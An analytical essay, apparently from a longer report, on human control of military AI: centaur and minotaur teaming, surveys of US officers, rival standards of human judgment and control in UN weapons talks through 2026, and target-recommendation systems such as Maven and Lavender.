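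By 2023 Scharre had dropped the claim that human-machine teams play the best chess. In a podcast with Sparrow, U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), he said they had been the best players for a time, but that chess programs had become so good that "the human just gets in the way". He gave no tournament figures, but he had relied on the analogy as much as anybody and had no obvious reason to concede the point if it was false. He added that Kasparov now preferred to compare the human to a shepherd, who picks the right program for a job and then leaves it to play.

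Directive 3000.09 requires something closer to the shepherd than to the centaur. A commander who chooses a weapon, sets its area and time limit, and sends it off has picked the right tool and let it work. Horowitz's future missile, which hunts for a target out of radio contact, would have a shepherd rather than a partner.

Human partners may stay useful in war for longer than they did in centaur chess. Chess has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and an undisputed result, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. Scharre told Sparrow that the real world offers far more possibilities, including more "clever, nefarious things" for an adversary to do. An enemy can paint a decoy, jam a radar or hide behind civilians, and no rulebook lists the options in advance. But this is only a reason to expect a delay, which could be short for a narrow task such as tracking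 missiles, because that resembles a game more than counter-insurgency does.

Chess also tests only part of Scharre's model. The human in a freestyle game is an operator and, at most, a fail-safe against blunders. Chess moves don't kill anyone, so the game has no role for a moral agent. If machines come to aim, plan and even detect their own errors better than people, the argument for a human operator fails, and so does much of the argument for a human fail-safe. The argument that a person should answer for a decision to kill is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on people outperforming machines.

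Games also show that a human partner may not recognize a machine's good advice. Scharre observed that programs for chess and the board game Go have found opening moves whose value human players could not see until much later in the game. He expected armed forces to welcome a machine that was fast or precise, but to hesitate over one whose advice was "spooky and weird". A person who rejects every strange move will discard the machine's best ideas along with its errors, but approving them all removes the human check.

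### The minotaur argument

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke agree with Scharre that people and machines will fight in teams, but doubt that people will lead those teams. They call their alternative the minotaur, after the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body, because an AI system makes the decisions and people carry them out.

They start from the observation that machines have improved faster at thinking than at moving. Software can plan routes, sort data and rank targets, but robots still struggle with mud, snow, stairs and unfamiliar objects. They think drones have hidden this gap, because the sky has few obstacles and nothing to pick up. People still have to haul ammunition, dig defences and clear buildings on land, and load weapons and service engines at sea. AI has become much better at planning and reasoning since 2023, which strengthens one half of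 this premise. They accept that better robots would change the situation, and progress in robotics could weaken the other half.

They infer from this gap that it will often be easier to replace the person who gives the orders than the person who carries them out. Their evidence comes from civilian work. At Amazon's warehouses, software chooses where to store goods so that workers can collect them quickly, and handheld devices show workers what to fetch and from which shelf. The workers could not find the goods otherwise. Lorry drivers increasingly follow routes that an algorithm sets while sensors monitor their driving. These cases show that minotaurs exist and can be efficient. They are weaker evidence about battle, because Amazon designs its own warehouses and no adversary is trying to disrupt them.

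Sparrow and Henschke's next premise is that people tend to defer to machines that have usually been right, and that they will often be correct to do so. A soldier's headset might combine data from drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras that the soldier cannot see, so ignoring its warning might get the whole squad killed. Sparrow and Henschke expect the software's advice to acquire "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders", even if the army still calls the software an assistant.

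The last step of the argument is that if fighting speeds up and minotaurs beat centaurs, an army that insists on human leadership will lose to one that does not. This step is the most speculative, because the two kinds of force have never fought each other. According to the paper itself, AI generals are not yet feasible, because military simulations do not represent weapons, terrain and people accurately enough for machines to learn command from them.

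On their account, humans can also be in the loop while a machine directs them. Consider a gun crew that must load each shell and fire it by hand at a target the computer has chosen. The crew is in the loop because the gun cannot fire without them, but they are also the body of a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the Phalanx and C-RAM are minotaurs too, if their operators rarely contradict the machine. This directly challenges Scharre's favourite example. Records of how often operators refuse a shot, and how often they are right to refuse, would do much to settle the question.

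They make a stronger ethical case for minotaurs than the metaphor suggests. An AI that identifies targets quickly could prevent attacks on friendly troops and save soldiers' lives, and commanders owe their soldiers protection from needless risk. They consider two objections. The first, a Kantian one, is that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die, and so treats them as mere tools. The second is that a machine's power over people is arbitrary because it cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons. They find both hard to defend, since human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes and cannot always justify an order to those who must obey it. The remaining objection is the feeling that putting a machine in command treats machines as better than people. They add that anyone who relies on this feeling faces a difficulty, because if machines may not tell people what to do,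 it is hard to see why machines may kill them.

In the podcast, Scharre mostly agreed with the paper. He called it compelling, and accepted that progress in language models had surprised him and that machines were doing office work before they could empty a waste basket. But he disagreed that the outcome is inevitable. He argued that countries choose how to use a technology, and that China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently. He therefore thought armed forces should ask which tasks people ought to keep even when machines could do them better, and he considered decisions about the use of force the core of the military profession. He also noted that the Pentagon was adopting AI slowly, spending about 1 percent of its budget on it at the time.

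Sparrow answered that competition makes such choices hard to sustain. If an enemy hands command to AI and starts winning, complaints that this is dehumanising will persuade few people. But when he had asked people who predicted that machines would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, few said yes. He also worried that human generals would lose their skills if machines did their work, leaving nobody to take over if the machines began to lose. And he thought no country should start a war because a machine chose to.

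This exchange changes the purpose of the centaur model. In 2015 Scharre offered it as a forecast about which teams would win. By 2023 he was defending it mainly as a choice about who ought to decide. That defense can hold even if centaurs are not the strongest fighters, but governments would then have to accept some military disadvantage.

Both pictures can also be accurate at the same time. Sparrow and Henschke concede that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary. An infantry squad that takes its orders from software is a minotaur, but the officer who assigned the squad and the software to a mission may be leading a centaur, although this may not reassure the soldiers much.

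### Which arrangements US officers trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about these arrangements (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). He randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups read about AI used at either the tactical or the strategic level, with either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a version that specified neither the level nor the type of oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

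Lushenko called human oversight of tactical AI "centaur warfare" and machine oversight of it "minotaur warfare". Officers were least comfortable with AI that made strategy under machine oversight, with trust 18.8 percent and support 18.3 percent below the baseline group's levels. When humans oversaw the strategic AI, trust was 10.5 percent below the baseline. Minotaur warfare drew the most support of the four arrangements, within about 6.5 percent of the baseline, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

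Lushenko sees a paradox in this. In a later podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he suggested that military culture had taught senior officers to support systems they did not trust. A less troubling explanation is that an officer may think a weapon unreliable and still want it, because the alternative is to go without one against an enemy who has it. The label "machine oversight" could also suggest either an AI that commands soldiers or a weapon that nobody supervises, and Sparrow and Henschke's argument is only about the former.

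A second experiment, also from October 2023, tested the technology's features in finer detail. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the same colleges to imagine the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Each officer rated nine scenarios that varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it killed, the number of US soldiers it saved and who regulated it. Lushenko's Brookings article *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 responses and over 800 observations, roughly consistent with nine ratings per officer.

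The officers' average trust, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.68 for "mixed-initiative" systems, which keep some human control, and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, with manually operated systems in between. This preference for a mixture over either extreme is roughly what the centaur model recommends. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

Civilian deaths affected their trust more than autonomy did. Moving from the fewest deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, while full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with systems that kept some human control. Precision made about as much difference as autonomy, with trust at 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference, although in the earlier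 survey officers who worried about falling behind rivals tended to trust AI more. Because the later survey assigned adopters at random, its result is better evidence that a rival's adoption does not itself create trust.

Both surveys used convenience samples, and neither shows what officers would do with a real system. Lushenko describes the 2026 results as evidence about strategic decision-making, but the scenario was about an army technology in a war, and he acknowledges that other researchers could test such decisions more directly. His terms also differ from the usual ones. In the 2026 article he counts systems that run without human oversight as a form of centaur warfare, which includes much of what Scharre meant the word to exclude.

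Younger people may see things differently. Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) examines the views of officers in training, and Lushenko said in the podcast that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare. Henschke responded to the general point by distinguishing people's trust in a system from whether the system deserves it. If an army can train cadets to trust a machine, their trust is poor evidence that the machine is trustworthy.

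## Appropriate human judgment and meaningful human control

Two rival standards describe how involved people should be in an attack. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many of the governments and campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase from the British campaign group Article 36. An operator who approves everything without looking meets neither standard. The two differ mainly over weapons that keep searching for targets after people have made their decisions.

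### The American standard

Directive 3000.09 does not define human judgment, but the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons explained the phrase in April 2016. The delegation said the right level of judgment depends on the weapon, the type of warfare, the setting and even the function within a weapon, since computers may do some jobs better than people.

The delegation also explained why it preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator could control every part of a weapon and still press the button by reflex whenever it recommended a strike, with almost no judgment. Conversely, a commander who picks out an enemy ship and fires a homing missile at it has exercised judgment, although nobody steers the missile.

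DiNapoli, the US Army lawyer who wants to drop the loop terms, thinks his government has read "control" too narrowly. A US working paper from 2018 repeatedly treated it as "manual control". In 2024 the United States told the UN Secretary-General that the key issue was ensuring that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders". DiNapoli replies that a state can do this only by controlling the machines.

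He is probably right that much of the dispute is about a word. But the American wording also allows a real difference, because a weapon can do exactly what a commander intended after the facts behind that intention have changed. The standard also has no stated minimum, so it is hard to name a weapon that would certainly fail it if a senior officer had thought carefully about its use.

### Four conditions for control

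Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" to the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014. In its briefing paper, it argued that people already expect somebody to control when, where and how weapons are used. It also argued that a person who pressed a "fire" button every time a light came on, with no other information, would not be in control.

By 2016 Article 36 had divided meaningful human control into parts that amount to four conditions. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, the setting and the intended result, and the weapon must be predictable enough for that information to be useful. The user also needs time to make a judgment and the power to intervene before it is too late. Finally, someone must be answerable for what happens.

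Other groups have since drawn up their own lists. DiNapoli compares four of these lists, from Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, a group of scholars who campaign for limits), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, the think tank where Scharre worked) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, which promotes the law of war).

| | Knowledge | Time to decide | Power to intervene | Someone answerable |
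|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area | Enough to deliberate on the target | Rapid way to suspend or abort | Not listed |
| CNAS, 2015 | Enough to ensure the attack is lawful | "Informed, conscious decisions" | Not listed | Not listed |
| Article 36, 2016 | Accurate information and predictable technology | Timely judgement | "Potential for timely intervention" | Accountability "to a certain standard" |
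| ICRC, 2017 | Understanding of the weapon and setting | Not listed | Supervision and ability to intervene | Not listed |

The CNAS version of "meaningful human control", by Scharre and Horowitz, omits the power to intervene and adds testing and training, which brings it close to the American standard of appropriate human judgment. A government could therefore accept the phrase without accepting what Article 36 means by it, and much of the dispute in Geneva has been about the measures the phrase would require.

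### Reasons and responsibility

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful control. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapts a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. They propose two conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

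The tracking condition requires the people and machines together to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use the system, and to the relevant facts around it. If a drone attacks anything shaped like an army lorry and nobody can stop it, it may destroy an army lorry, as its commander wanted. But it is not tracking the commander's reasons, because it would also attack an ambulance of the same shape.

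Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. A signature from a junior officer who did not know how the software worked would not satisfy the condition.

This account does not require a person to be closely involved in the decision to fire. If better sensors let the drone recognise ambulances, the account implies that human control over it increases, even though no person does anything more. Campaigners may find this hard to accept. The account also needs a way to decide whose reasons count when, for example, a commander wants the attack finished by dusk and a lawyer wants the target checked again.

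Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, propose a more rule-based approach. They use a five-step scale rather than a single level of control for every weapon. From strictest to loosest, a person chooses the target unaided, chooses from a machine's suggestions, approves the machine's choice, has a limited time to veto it, or does nothing after switching the weapon on. "If-then" rules determine which step applies, based on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. The strictest control is the default, and looser control needs an internationally agreed exception, such as one allowing veto-only control of defences against incoming missiles.

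This keeps the flexibility of the American standard but no longer lets whichever commander is in charge decide what is appropriate. The drawback is that states would have to agree on the rules.

### Three cases

The first example is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless an officer presses "hold" within 15 seconds. It meets the American standard because the captain knows what the gun shoots at and has decided that the danger justifies switching it on. On the open sea, it also meets Article 36's conditions fairly well, because missiles are distinctive targets, the captain is answerable, and the officer has some chance to intervene. Its weak point is time, since 15 seconds may be enough to notice a friendly helicopter but is hardly enough for the deliberation that ICRAC wants. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would still allow the gun as a defensive exception.

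A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one to destroy any tank of a certain model in a square 10 kilometres across within the next hour. Under US policy the munition is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review, but its use can still satisfy the requirement for human judgment because the commander chose the type of target, the place and the time, and had good reasons for each.

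Article 36's conditions are much harder to meet. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of autonomous weapons will probably not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". The commander's knowledge also goes out of date. If a photograph taken at launch shows no civilians within 15 kilometres of the square, a column of refugees moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be beside the tanks 45 minutes later. An operator could look at what the munition has found and call it off, but only over a working radio link. A munition without one fails outright the condition that a person be able to intervene.

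The type of target affects how serious this is. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary use. A weapon sent to attack the bus might arrive after it has stopped being a lawful target. A tank is military by nature and does not change status like this, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to such objects and ban those that target people. These limits would make the munition less dangerous to civilians but would not restore anyone's power to stop it.

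In the last case, an officer must approve every strike that a computer recommends. The computer sends a recommendation every 30 seconds, but a proper check takes five minutes. The officer is in the loop, because no strike happens without approval. But the officer lacks the time and knowledge that Article 36 requires, and also fits the American delegation's 2016 description of someone who presses the button by reflex. Human involvement is therefore inadequate by both standards, even though the arrangement would pass a test that asked only whether a human was in the loop.

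American policy helps less with this case than the American explanation does. The directive's requirement covers how weapons are designed, and an ordinary guided bomb lets people exercise as much judgment as they like. The problem is the pace of work and the software that makes recommendations, which the directive generally leaves out.

The two standards therefore diverge on loitering munitions. The American standard allows a person to finish exercising judgment at launch, while Article 36's requires someone to remain informed and able to intervene for as long as the weapon is selecting targets.

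### DiNapoli's case against the loop

DiNapoli has four objections to describing AI by whether a person is in or on the loop. One is that nobody can say where the loop begins and ends. In his example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop of driving but on the loop of speed control. If the car can also steer and park itself, it is unclear which system investigators should judge after a crash. People disagree even about simpler arrangements. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counted a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, in his book *The Centaur's Dilemma*, argued that a person is always in it, because people write the code and choose to deploy the machine.

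Another objection is that the terms set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, so a "warm body" with nothing to contribute is as much in the loop as an expert who catches mistakes. DiNapoli cites a law-review article, *Humans in the Loop*, that identifies nine roles people in the loop can play, including correcting errors, slowing the machine down, taking the blame and keeping a job that would otherwise disappear.

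He also thinks the terms draw attention away from designers and testers. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to a news outlet DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

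His last objection is that the terms put the machine at the centre and define people by their position around it, when people should be at the centre of war. This objection is more about emphasis than accuracy.

He replaces the loop with a baseline test, under which control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do so as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking in a park with his own child and a neighbour's. The father can rely on his own child to stop at the road when told, because he has taught the child for years, but he may have to take the neighbour's child by the hand. Similarly, an army might supervise a thoroughly tested weapon less closely than a new one.

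The test requires understanding. DiNapoli considers an intelligence analyst's control an illusion if the analyst carefully words a request for ten priority targets but even the software's developer does not know how the software picks them. The officer with 30 seconds for each strike would fail too. The loitering munition could pass after enough testing, and so could C-RAM, the gun that protects bases, even in its fully automatic mode. DiNapoli endorses the argument that the engineers who programmed the gun supply the judgment in that mode.

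This is the weakest part of his case. Engineers can work out in advance what an incoming shell looks like on radar, but they cannot know that a friendly helicopter is flying home early tonight. Testing makes a weapon more predictable but provides no information about the current situation, so it cannot fully replace a person who is watching. The ICRC has similarly doubted that human control during development and launch can make up for little or no control while the weapon is selecting targets.

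DiNapoli rejects a general requirement that humans be able to intervene, partly because it conflicts with what states already do. He cites a count of at least 30 countries with autonomous or semi-autonomous defences. But the existence of these defensive systems does not show that the same autonomy is acceptable in a munition searching for targets over a town. His own standard also lacks a precise threshold. He sees that as a strength, since courts have long worked with vague standards such as the "reasonable person". But courts have had many cases in which to work out what that phrase means, while much of the evidence about military targeting is secret.

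DiNapoli also wants people involved for a reason that goes beyond obeying the law. In his example, an armed drone follows a group of fighters through a city. It holds fire in a crowded street, then shoots in a quieter one and kills a few civilians. The law might permit this, but one block later the fighters would have been alone, and DiNapoli thinks a person might have waited. Designers could presumably program a drone to wait too, but they would first have to anticipate the situation.

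### What the loop terms can still do

The best defence of the loop terms is that they answer a narrower question well, namely what happens if the person does nothing. That question has a definite answer for any single action, and an engineer can find it by examining the software or leaving the console alone. The answer doesn't show that the person is paying attention, but it is still useful, and no comparable test can show whether control is meaningful.

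Most of the objections can then be met by using the terms properly. Instead of the ambiguous "the driver is on the loop," a speaker should name the action, as in "the car brakes unless the driver overrides it." The missing threshold is a problem only for someone who takes the label as proof of good judgment. The terms also don't prevent an inquiry from blaming a designer. DiNapoli himself accepts that they may be useful for isolated, well-defined decisions, and he uses them to explain two of his three modes of control.

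These terms work badly as promises, because an official who says that a human will always be in the loop has not said how much time the human will have or what they will know. A government could be more precise by stating the default for each action and the conditions under which a person supervises or approves it.

### The text of the UN experts

Governments have argued over these terms for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiaries. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts worked on a list of "elements" for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined the rival standards in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

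It then listed measures to achieve this. A human must assess the legal obligations. Users should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example through machine learning in the field, without human intervention. States should also make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.

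Because of those two conjunctions, a loitering munition with no radio link could comply if it were limited to tanks, one square, one hour and a few attacks, and destroyed itself at the end. So even this draft, which included the word "control", was closer to the American position than to Article 36's on the main point where the standards differ.

In its working paper, the ICRC supported a later draft, from July 2026, as a basis for negotiations. It particularly wanted to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control and the requirements for predictable, reliable weapons. But that draft no longer included the restriction to military objects, and it did not ban weapons that target people.

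At the final session in early September, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours behind closed doors cutting more of the text, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. They reportedly removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a duty to consider ethics, and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

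These cuts do not permit anything that the law of war forbids, and the text was not binding. But the United States already tests its own weapons for much of what it struck out, which suggests that it objects less to the practices than to an international text that could make them obligatory.

The experts formally adopted the report on 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting overrun its deadline.

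According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the outcome's definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its purpose. On that reading, intending to use a weapon only semi-autonomously would not take it outside the definition. On target groups, however, the chair's reading closely matches the American directive's.

The speakers also called the main requirement "control and human judgment", reversing the earlier order. If the adopted text uses this wording, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

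### Where governments stand

The American and Russian positions are similar in practice but not in wording. The United States avoids the term "human control" and prefers voluntary norms. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but told the September meeting that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war.

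China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a narrow class of weapons. Its 2022 paper to the experts described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves by itself. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. In September 2026 China asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work.

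The United Kingdom uses a third phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". Its 2022 defence AI policy ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement, but allowed that involvement to be real-time supervision or limits set in advance. The second option would allow the loitering munition. At the September meeting, Britain welcomed the experts' report and called for a mandate with broad support, but did not ask for treaty negotiations.

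NATO has no common position on autonomous weapons. The principles in its 2021 AI strategy call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is closer to supervising a system than to approving its actions. NATO members disagree about a treaty. Belgium helped lead the campaign for one in 2026, while Turkey said the experts' work should not be a step towards one.

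Support for negotiations has grown. In September 2025, 42 states jointly declared the rolling text a good enough basis to start, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) calls a highlight of the meeting. By August 2026, over 70 states had said the same, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of the total, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). A later figure of 98 states measures something different. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests firm support, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

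### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva for five days in November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. A majority was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and any party can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, but the account is specific and its ending matches other reports. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate"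 and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

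The United States and Russia both opposed a binding treaty, but Løvold attributes the objections in the last hours to Russia alone. It is therefore uncertain whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version.

Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments frustrated with the same convention went outside it to negotiate bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and neither the United States nor Russia joined either ban. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could define human control as strictly as Article 36 wants, but it would probably not bind the countries whose weapons most worry its supporters.

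## Software that recommends targets

A decision-support system for targeting is software that finds possible targets, ranks them or matches them with weapons, and leaves a person to approve the strike. The software does not fire weapons, and the person is formally in the loop, but the software may already have made most of the choices that person is approving by the time they see a target.

### One target, from sensor to signature

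In an invented example, an air force is looking for hidden missile stores in a town of 2,000 buildings, 20 of which are stores. The software uses satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls and old database entries to score each building by how closely it resembles known stores, and lists those that score high enough. The list includes 18 of the 20 stores, but also 2 percent of the other 1,980 buildings, or about 40. The software has sorted about 98 percent of the buildings correctly, yet only 18 of the 58 on its list, or 31 percent, are stores.

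The software then ranks the 58 buildings and pairs each with a bomb and an available aircraft. The officer opens number seven and sees a photograph of a roof, a score of 91, two reports of lorries arriving at night, and an estimate that the building is empty after ten in the evening. The officer doesn't see the 1,942 buildings that the software dropped, two of which are stores, or a report that a furniture company rents number seven, which the software gave little weight. The photograph may be three years old, but the officer will know this only if the designers chose to display the date.

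The person who signs off on a strike authorises one bomb on one roof at one time. They also accept, usually without anyone mentioning it, that the old database entries are correct, the cut-off score is sensible and the software left out nothing important.

Checking the whole list takes the officer nearly ten hours at ten minutes per building, but less than 20 minutes at 20 seconds per building. About two-thirds of the list is wrong, so the accuracy of the strikes depends mostly on these checks, which are also the easiest part of the process to shorten.

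### Why Directive 3000.09 does not cover it

The software in the example selects targets but cannot engage them, so the directive probably excludes it as an autonomous system that is not a weapon. An officer selected the bomb's target, so the bomb is semi-autonomous at most and needs no senior review either. Both the software and the bomb comply with the directive, which sets no minimum time for the officer to consider a target.

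Whether the directive applies also depends on where the software runs. If software on a semi-autonomous drone ranks targets for the operator, it has to meet the directive's standards for design and testing, but the same software on a server at headquarters probably does not. The law of war applies to the strike in both cases, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

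### Project Maven

The Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, because analysts had more footage than they could watch. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that combines many kinds of intelligence and supports targeting. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made the system a formal program of record in March 2026.

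Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. These results show how far accuracy can drop when conditions change, but they are a poor guide to how the current software performs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to limit military AI, calls Maven the clearest example of automated target recognition improving accuracy and reducing analysts' mistakes. Shabibi (2026) replies in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

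Shabibi's main example is the October 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most American sensors were watching his compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

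If this account is right, the software worked as its designers intended and correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander judged whether the people in it were a threat. Better detection can therefore lead to more mistaken strikes if people find more things to attack but get no better at establishing what they are.

The headline claim is that deaths rose when the military adopted AI, but the number and kind of strikes may also have changed, so AI may not have caused the rise. The claim that Maven improved precision has a similar problem. Testing either claim would require comparing similar strikes made with and without the software.

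### Lavender and the 20-second review

Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza, marks people instead of vehicles or buildings. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

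If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. At 20 seconds per name, ten officers could review all 37,000 names in less than three working days.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

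Part of this dispute is about terminology, but a database that helps analysts decide whom to attack is a decision-support system, whatever the army calls it. The more important disagreement is about how analysts check the targets. A rule that they must verify targets doesn't establish how long they took or what they looked at. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the organisation has documented several automated Israeli tools in Gaza, only some of which use AI. A critic interviewed by Responsible Statecraft wanted policymakers to press Israel on what its human review actually involves. Israel could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long reviewers spend on each target and how often they reject one.

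Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop a weapon that is obviously malfunctioning, but neither that nor the reported 20 seconds is enough to find out who is in a house.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. In a June court filing, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven workflows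 used to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. News reports said Maven also included Anthropic's model Claude while the company and the Pentagon were fighting over its contract.

AI, including language models, was part of the targeting process, but how it contributed is much less clear. "Contributed to workflows" could mean anything from recommending a target to formatting a report. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in 40 days and called the pace "near unprecedented", but Just Security cautions that nobody can definitively conclude that AI made that pace possible.

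The totals don't measure how carefully anyone checked the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work at once, and some preparation may have happened before the war. If a proper check takes one person an hour, 125 people could check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, which a large headquarters might manage. But Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

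### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. American databases had listed the compound as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps site. Commercial satellite images indicate that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the neighbouring base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

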